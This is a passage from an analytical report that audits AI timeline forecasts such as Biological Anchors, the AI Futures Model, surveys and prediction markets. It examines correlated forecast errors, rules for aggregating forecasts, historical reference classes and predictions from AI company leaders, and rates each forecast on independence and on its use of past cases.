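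variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The standard error of the average is the square root of this. If three forecasts each have a standard error of 4 years and are independent, their average has a standard error of 2.3 years. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 3.7 years, hardly better than a single forecast. More forecasts don't help much either:

| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
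|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.8 | 3.7 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |

In October 2022, Epoch AI counted 314 forecasters behind Metaculus's date for AGI. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reported nearly 2,000 responses. If any two forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the larger crowd would reduce a standard error of 2.8 years by less than two days, even if each response came from a different person.

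Forecasts agree more when their errors are correlated. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 years, two independent forecasts would differ by about 4.5 years on average, but two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would differ by only about 2 years. So when forecasts are close together, the forecasters may be accurate or may share most of their errors, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

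In their guidelines on combining forecasts, Armstrong and colleagues recommend independent judges, dissimilar models and diverse methods. Combining diverse methods reduced error by an average of 15% in their studies, about half the 29% reduction that averaging just two independent, equally accurate forecasts should give. The forecasts in those studies therefore probably shared a good deal of error.

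Until AGI arrives, nobody can calculate the correlation between errors in AGI forecasts, so an auditor can only look for what the forecasters have in common.

### *Biological Anchors*: many anchors, one growth rate

Cotra's 2020 report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such an AI, so Cotra made several estimates from biology, called anchors:

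- Lifetime: the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime.
- Neural network: the computation needed to train a network comparable to the human brain. There are short, medium and long versions, depending on how far ahead the AI has to plan.
- Genome: a similar estimate that takes the size of the network from the human genome.
- Evolution: the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history.

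The estimates ran from 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵², at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, with only 5% for the lifetime anchor, and combined them into one probability distribution. The report then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, based on how quickly algorithms would improve, computation would get cheaper and companies' spending would grow.

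Those growth forecasts applied to every anchor. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and assumes constant growth:

years needed = log(required operations ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The next table applies both rates to the central estimates that CeSIA gives for four of the anchors, counting from mid-2020:

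| Anchor | Operations | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium | 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column because the report assumed that growth would eventually slow. But correcting the growth rate moves every anchor's date earlier, and averaging the anchors can't fix an error they all share.

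Averaging did help with the anchors themselves. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast.

Most of the growth error came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 68% a year, but Cotra chose a lower rate because transformative AI seemed a harder target than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input that had received the least attention.

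Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra's report for entering important inputs, such as the shared growth rate, as fixed values instead of ranges. If Cotra had let that rate vary, all the anchors' dates would have moved together, and the final forecast would have had a wider range. The published forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly by setting a lower threshold for transformative AI and partly by giving more weight to the possibility that scaling up deep learning would be enough. In 2025, John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's, and got AGI in 2030. Given these revisions, the framework seems to have been more useful than its original date. However, Cotra's original milestone was an economic transformation, so AGI in 2030 wouldn't by itself disprove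 a date around 2050 for that transformation.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging the anchors was a mistake, because averaging works when several noisy methods estimate the same thing. For example, if you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But averaging can't fix estimates that come from an unsound process, such as the evolution anchor, which gets over 90% of its computation from nematode worms. The objection is right in principle, because two wild guesses that happen to cancel out don't support the number between them. In this case, though, the anchors weren't what made the date late.

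The neural network anchors also share the assumption that the AI architectures of 2022 can scale to AGI. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)* gives reasons to doubt this. If those architectures can't, all of these anchors could give too early a date.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also combined three anchors to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need: time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company.

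For the revenue anchor, they compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results on about 40 benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

Using revenue growth as an anchor takes a lot of judgment. Wiblin (2026) calculated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The AI Futures Project assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

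Each forecaster chose weights for the three anchors and mixed the resulting forecasts. Uplift got the most weight, because the uplift an Automated Coder would need is clearer than the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to one.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was "struck" that the three anchors had "independently" given similar dates, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. The agreement made him slightly more confident. He also compared events with his own *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He called this an "interesting convergence" too, and moved his forecast one month earlier.

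A footnote in the same update weakens the claim of independence. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Not looking helps, but an experienced forecaster can tell roughly what date a five-month doubling time implies without running the model.

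The three anchors do use different kinds of data. METR's tests, employees' reports and customers' payments can each mislead for different reasons, so the agreement is worth something. But the anchors also have a lot in common:

- Data: Anthropic is behind much of the evidence on both uplift and revenue, so an unusually good year for one company would make both dates earlier.
- People: the same forecasters chose the inputs for every anchor. Because Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland on uplift's doubling time, even their separate forecasts aren't fully independent.
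- Model: all three anchors use the same simulation, with the same forecasts of computing power and the same assumptions about AI research.

The comparison with *AI 2027* isn't an outside check either, because it starts from a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write.

Fast growth also makes it easier for forecasts to agree closely. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026. If it grows sixfold a year, it will reach $500 billion in September 2027 and $2 trillion in June 2028. A fourfold disagreement about the revenue that corresponds to an Automated Coder therefore changes the forecast arrival date by only nine months. Three anchors can agree to within a year even if the guesses behind them are poor.

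Using three anchors did nothing to prevent the shared model from underestimating how much AI would speed up progress by November.

Two of the forecasters tried to allow for errors in the model. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later than the model's to account for unknown mistakes. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%. Halstead's wider range was a sensible response to an error that averaging the anchors couldn't remove.

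### Do surveys, markets and models confirm each other?

Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted toward earlier dates. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that this consistency strengthens the signal because the methods are independent. They later warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors", and that there are few independent models or modelers.

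The methods differ, but the people using them follow the same news. Wiblin says that many experts pushed back their AGI dates during 2025, then reversed after coding agents improved sharply at the end of the year. The evidence behind the reversal included METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's revenue, which the AI Futures Project also used in August. Cotra had also extended METR's time horizons in January.

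Forecasters also read each other. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, drew on several published models when he estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. The intended readers listed in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* include people who "defer to the report" for their own timelines. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan gave feedback on the RAND review.

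If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters should all move their dates earlier. But it's a mistake to count that news as new evidence each time another forecaster responds to it.

For example, suppose everyone starts with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and two forecasters then raise it to 70%. If they found separate evidence, someone who learns of both should multiply the odds:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 5.4, or a probability of 84%

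If both forecasters were responding to the same METR chart, the right answer is still 70%.

The survey is the most independent of the three kinds of evidence. Its median forecast shifted to an earlier date between 2022 and 2023, before METR had published any time horizons, and it covered AI researchers in general instead of a small group of forecasters. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have influenced both the researchers and the forecasters on Metaculus.

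The three methods agree much less on the date than on the direction of change. In early 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, 14 years earlier than the survey's. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting site needs a milestone that someone can check, and such milestones are usually narrower and easier to reach.

Their claim is therefore right about the direction but overstates how independent the methods are. A shift across all three methods is better evidence than a shift in one, but much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

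### Combining across groups

Members of one team tend to change their minds together. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier, and the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts can even out their personal differences but can't remove an error they both make in reading the same evidence.

Suppose forecasters on one team have errors with a correlation of 0.8, while forecasters from different groups have a correlation of 0.3. These figures are only illustrative. If everyone has a standard error of 4 years:

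| Who is in the average | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Three people from one team | 3.7 years |
| Ten people from one team | 3.6 years |
| One person from each of three groups | 2.9 years |

Even if each of the three outsiders had a standard error of 5.1 years, their average would be as accurate as that of three team members. A forecaster who wants a better average should therefore look for someone competent who disagrees before asking another colleague. The groups don't have to reach a consensus, which can be hard. In one tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed after months of discussion.

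Forecasts have to be about the same event to be averaged. Metaculus's 2033 and the survey's 2047 average to 2040, but the dates refer to different milestones, so 2040 isn't a forecast of either.

Epoch AI published one of the most detailed aggregates of AI timelines, using forecasts from the early 2020s. Its staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and kept explicit models apart from overall judgments:

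| Forecast | Type | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Model | 2052 | 50% |
| Davidson's estimate from how long AI research has gone without success | Model | After 2100 | 28% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | Model | After 2100 | 16% |
| Number of major discoveries still needed | Model | After 3000 | 3% |
| Detailed simulation of a human brain | Model | 2064 | 3% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | Judgment | 2043 | 40% |
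| Metaculus | Judgment | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's 2022 update | Judgment | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 2060 | 12% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | Judgment | 2059 | 8% |

The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. One staff member gave *Biological Anchors* 42% of the weight among the models, and another gave it 83%. The two groups of forecasts overlap, because Cotra's 2022 update used the same model as *Biological Anchors* and Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Treating the two medians as separate evidence therefore counts some of the same work twice.

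### Does the averaging rule matter?

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities directly but combined the judgments using the geometric mean of the odds. These methods can give very different results. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 1) corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

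Another option is to take the median of the forecasters' medians. With Epoch AI's weights, this would put the models' combined date between 2052 and 2064 instead of 2089. Unlike the average of the probabilities, the median ignores how far beyond 2100 the late forecasts extend. Epoch AI found that the aggregate was even more sensitive to the averaging rule than to the weights.

The best rule for combining survey forecasts is still unclear. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rated medians' effect on the combined survey result as "high", but its confidence that using them was an improvement as "very low".

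AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a simpler aggregate, the median of participants' medians. The 2025 version was about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI revenue growth. A median can remove the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can't correct an error that most participants share.

The rule used to combine forecasts can move the resulting date by decades, so anyone who publishes an aggregate should also publish the individual forecasts and weights, as Epoch AI did. Readers can then try another rule or remove a forecast that repeats evidence they have already counted.

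### Ratings for independence

These ratings measure whether the forecaster combined forecasts from people or methods that could have gone wrong in different ways.

| Forecast | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Partly followed | Cotra combined several estimates of the computation needed, but dated them all with the same growth forecasts |
| Full Takeoff Model | Broken | Davidson extended Cotra's framework instead of combining it with a different one |
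| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast | Partly followed | FutureSearch supplied its own estimates, but used the same structure as Lifland and Jurkovic |
| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Partly followed | The three anchors use different data, but share a model and the people who chose the inputs |
| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Partly followed | They compared several extrapolations, but relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic |
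| Survey of AI researchers | Followed | Thousands of researchers answered separately, though they all work in one field |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Partly followed | Many people take part, but they can usually see the current combined forecast before giving their own |
| Dates from company leaders | Cannot be applied | The leaders didn't show whose forecasts, if any, they had combined |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Cannot be applied | Narayanan and Kapoor give no date to combine with others |

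## Can past technologies serve as a guide?

Most AI forecasters extrapolate from measurements of AI itself. They could instead look at how similar past projects turned out. Forecasters call a set of such projects a reference class.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He was working with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and asked each member how long their proposal would take. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known this record but hadn't used it in making an estimate.

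Kahneman's colleague knew which projects were similar. With AI, people disagree about that from the start.

### Structured analogies

People often stop looking for comparisons once they find one that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its decision makers relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and looked no further. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

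The structured-analogies procedure, whose large error reductions come from small studies, makes people look for more cases:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, ideally between five and 20.
3. Each expert independently lists as many past cases as possible.
4. The experts note how each case resembles the present one and how it differs, rate the similarity from 0 to 10, and say which of the possible outcomes the case matches.
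5. The administrator takes the outcome of each expert's top-rated case. The most common of these outcomes is the forecast.

The experts supply the information, but a fixed rule produces the forecast, so they can't easily bend it toward the answer they expected.

Green and Armstrong tested an early version of structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid and a threat to bomb a neighboring country's dam. Experts using unaided judgment picked the right outcome 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, but the difference varied widely between conflicts. Analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment on the dam (92% to 50%) and less accurate on a nurses' pay dispute (57% to 73%). The best results, 60% correct, came from experts who thought of at least two analogies and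 had direct experience of the closest one. Few experts could meet that condition for AGI, because hardly anyone alive has worked through a comparable change.

Nobody seems to have published an AGI forecast that used the full procedure. The review by Sarma and colleagues has no section on the method. The procedure would be fairly cheap to run. An administrator could ask ten historians of technology to list cases in which machines took over most of a skilled occupation, and to say how many years that took after the first working machine.

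What people use instead are informal analogies, usually one at a time:

| Analogy | Forecast it suggests | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large effects, spread over decades | Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them |
| Industrial Revolution | A lasting jump in economic growth | Its machines mostly replaced muscle, not research |
| Nuclear weapons | A sudden leap in ability | A chain reaction needs a critical mass, and AI has no known equivalent |

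The choice among these analogies largely determines the forecast. Unless forecasters list the cases they considered and rejected, readers can't tell whether the analogy led to the conclusion or was chosen to fit it.

### Treating each year of research as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried much more carefully to forecast AGI from reference classes. He asks what chance of AGI by 2036 someone should assign if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

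Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Before the first trial, the forecaster chooses a probability that it will succeed, written as 1/N. Every failure then lowers the estimate a little:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + failed years)

The chance of success within the next m years is:

m ÷ (N + failed years + m − 1)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%.

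The 1/300 comes mainly from one reference class, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes omits the failures, though, so Davidson lowered the estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. Other reference classes give other answers. The last column moves the calculation forward to the end of 2026, assuming that AGI hasn't arrived by then:

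| First-trial probability | Basis | Chance by 2036, from 2020 | Chance by 2036, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | No reference class | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic reading | 12% | 8% |
| 1/170 | How often mathematicians settled notable conjectures | 6% | 4% |
| 1/300 | Ambitious technologies, cautious reading | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | Low end of Davidson's preferred range | 1.5% | 0.9% |

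The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities when you know nothing about the subject. Davidson rejects it because it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI, many more trials fit into the years before 2036, and Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 15%. Plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%, and Davidson arrived at 8% after weighing several versions together.

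The last column of the table shows the method's main weakness. Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems went from writing short passages of text to completing tasks that take a person a week. The model counts that period only as six more failures to reach AGI, so the chance of AGI by 2036 went down. Davidson knew the method left out evidence about how close AI was to the goal, and offered the result as a starting point for forecasters to update. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term chances too high because AI was still so limited, but today it probably makes them much too low.

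The calculation is still useful against the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. A forecaster can get a very low probability from this framework only by starting from the assumption that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years of research.

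A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly state. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent trials. But Davidson also compared that model with one in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and the yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of each other after the first few decades. The model's structure therefore seems to matter less than the starting probability. This doesn't fully answer the commenter, because nobody knows how to choose the starting probability.

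### How often does technology jump?

Historical cases can also help with a narrower question, whether AI is likely to improve in a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, looked for such leaps in other technologies. It measured them in years of ordinary progress:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last record

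For example, suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year, and five years after the last record of 600, a new record reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and finished studying 38 trends. Ten events clearly jumped ahead of an established trend by at least a century of progress, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

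Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic of the ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The others included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, whose owners never filled its holds.

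The researchers went looking for jumps, so 12 out of 38 is not a reliable estimate of how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons were enormously more powerful per kilogram than ordinary explosives, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the same blast. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warned against picking a measure and a time window to fit a story, and cases like this make that easy to do.

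The assumed curve matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fitted the data better. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI time horizons are growing superexponentially would likewise disagree about whether a new model was a jump.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress could also miss a jump in AI that changes the world very abruptly. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of past progress. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, a jump in the time horizon from 40 hours to a full work year would equal only 3.3 years. The horizon would have to jump from 40 hours to about 2,900 work years to reach the threshold.

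Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of ten years or more. Two trends are too few to show much, but they don't support the idea that AI is unusually prone to jumps.

Two other findings may be more useful to AI forecasters. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The second finding is that steady progress can cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. AI might similarly improve for years at a job without replacing anyone, then replace many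 people once it became reliable enough to work alone.

### Is economic growth due to speed up again?

The forecast from Davidson's model depends on the starting year. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and if every year since then counts as a failed trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. But very little changed in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by how much the world economy grew, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 220 modern years, and the chance is 2.7%.

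Some researchers treat this long acceleration as a reference class of its own. The economist Robin Hanson divided history into periods of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The first transition made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second made it about 67 times as fast. A third transition of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

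David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to 12,000 years of estimated world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Output can't become infinite, and Roodman didn't present this as a literal forecast, but the result suggests that an explosion in growth would be consistent with the distant past.

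World economic growth, however, has slowed since the 1960s, and in the richest countries output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. Ben Garfinkel also argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that economic estimates for ancient times are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. They fit a few separate bursts of growth about as well, and a burst with its own cause is little help in predicting when the next will come.

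Both readings depend on why growth sped up. In the usual explanation, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if companies could turn their profits into more AI researchers, much as farmers once turned surplus food into more people. But that requires AI that can do the work of researchers, and the timeline forecasts are estimates of when such AI will arrive. Economic history can therefore make very fast growth after AGI more believable, but it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

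### Does AI have a usable reference class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no usable reference class for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers can predict accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, accidents with mass deaths and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether people could build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

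They call this "a matter of degree, not kind", because analysts always need some judgment to choose a reference class. Their argument is convincing for extinction but applies less strongly to AGI dates, since other research fields have at least pursued ambitious goals and reached some. Still, Davidson's range of 1% to 18% shows that the problem remains. The lack of a good reference class also doesn't make a catastrophe unlikely.

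### The case for slow diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor also base their prediction of slow change on past cases, chiefly electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products (innovation) and the spread of those products (diffusion). Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of firms adopt the tool.

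Electricity shows why the last stage can be slow. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. Owners first had to replace buildings designed around a single steam engine with ones where each machine had its own motor.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add evidence from AI itself. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They conclude that the number of users who *have access* to AI is the wrong thing to measure.

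The analogy only partly passes the tests applied to the others. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the cases themselves, and someone else could have chosen smartphones, which most American adults owned by 2013, six years after the first iPhone. The cases are also only partly similar to AI. Electricity needed new wires and new buildings, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release a new ability to everyone at once, but they reply that habits, organizations and laws still change slowly, which is a good reply in the case of hospitals and courts.

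Their forecast is hard to check, however. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns adoption rather than ability. When asked about 2027, they said the world would look much like it did in 2025, and they decline to give scenarios for later years. Data on actual use would be a fairer test, and so far the data are mixed. Few companies have reached Anthropic's level of revenue so quickly, but in May 2026 its annualized revenue was still only about 0.04% of world economic output.

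Slow diffusion isn't a reason to expect late AGI, though it is often taken as one. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with the AI Futures Project about AI companies, which adopt their own inventions without needing permission from a hospital or court. If AI speeds up research there, its abilities could grow quickly while most workplaces barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, since improving an AI's design doesn't remove obstacles outside it. But they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

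The history of electricity is decent evidence about how soon AI will transform a hospital but weak evidence about how soon it will automate AI research.

### What counts as an "outside view"?

Forecasters often describe arguments from past cases as taking the "outside view", as opposed to reasoning about the details of the case at hand. Kokotajlo, who had worked on the AI Impacts study, objected to this habit in a 2021 essay, "Taboo 'Outside View'". The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, as in Kahneman's story, but people had come to use it also for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting claims that sound strange. Kokotajlo argued that this gave those methods the good reputation of reference classes, although researchers had never tested them in the same way. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

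This is good advice, and it applies to predictions of fast and slow change alike. Davidson's calculation, Roodman's curve and the comparison with electricity have little in common, though each could be presented as an outside view. Green and Armstrong's experiment doesn't support any of them, because it tested a group of experts following fixed rules. One writer choosing one analogy is much closer to the unaided judgment that did barely better than guessing.

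Past cases can still be useful despite Kokotajlo's objection. A forecaster who says "AI will spread like electricity" can list the other technologies they considered, explain why electricity is the closest match and say what would show that the comparison had failed.

### Ratings for past cases

These ratings measure whether the forecaster used several relevant past cases, chose them openly and considered how they differ from AI. There is less evidence for these principles than for combining forecasts, so a poor rating here should count for less.

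| Forecast | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | Partly followed | Cotra used evolution and human development as cases of intelligence arising, but weighted them by personal judgment |
| Full Takeoff Model | Partly followed | Davidson used past returns to research on chips and software, but no cases of a comparable technology arriving |
| *AI 2027* and its timelines forecast | Broken | The forecasters relied on AI trends and their own estimates, without a set of comparable technologies |
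| AI Futures Model, up to August 2026 | Broken | The forecasters added more data about AI, but still no set of comparable technologies |
| November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues | Broken | All of their extrapolations use recent data about AI |
| Survey of AI researchers | Cannot be applied | The median answers don't show which past cases the respondents considered |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Cannot be applied | The combined forecasts don't show this either |
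| Dates from company leaders | Cannot be applied | The leaders gave no past cases that an auditor could check |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Partly followed | Narayanan and Kapoor explain their cases and how they bear on AI, but didn't have independent experts choose or rate them |

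## How do AI forecasters handle expert judgment, bias and disclosure?

Even the most detailed models of AI progress depend on numbers that somebody had to guess, and some prominent forecasts are nothing but a guess. Eight of Armstrong and colleagues' guidelines deal with the problems this causes. The evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence for combining forecasts:

| Guideline | Papers | Measured benefit |
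|---|---|---|
| Avoid unaided judgment | 2 | 45% error reduction, from one paper |
| Ask for reasons against the forecast | 2 | 8% error reduction, from one paper |
| Avoid unstructured adjustments to a model's output | 4 | 64% error reduction, from one paper |
| Disclose data and methods fully | 1 | A correlation, but no error figure |
| Vary the wording of questions | None | None |
| Conceal the purpose of the forecast | None | None |
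| Specify multiple hypotheses and methods | None | None |
| Obtain signed ethics statements | None | None |

The last four may still be good advice, but nobody has shown that breaking them makes a forecast less accurate.

### Dates from company leaders

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives his range earlier in the year as three to five years. Part of that change comes from the passage of time. If he gave the earlier range in February, it ran from early 2029 to early 2031. The new one runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the near end moved only a few months earlier.

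Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed a test to help people decide whether AGI has arrived, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity. But he gave no trend, model or probability to support his forecast of two to three years.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave a more detailed forecast in an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI three to six years later.

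Legg has given similar dates for a long time. Aigazine describes a probability curve he published in 2009 that peaks in the mid-2020s and has an average of about 2028. He may have been consistent because his early argument was good or because he was reluctant to change his mind. Either way, outsiders can score his probabilities once the dates have passed.

The least detailed forecast comes from the investor Nathan Benaich, whose State of AI Report, published in October 2026, ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", without defining the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it.

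Forecasting research gives some reason to distrust such dates. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that when a situation is complex and uncertain, experts using unaided judgment do no better than non-experts. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar result for AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 timeline predictions and found that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed.

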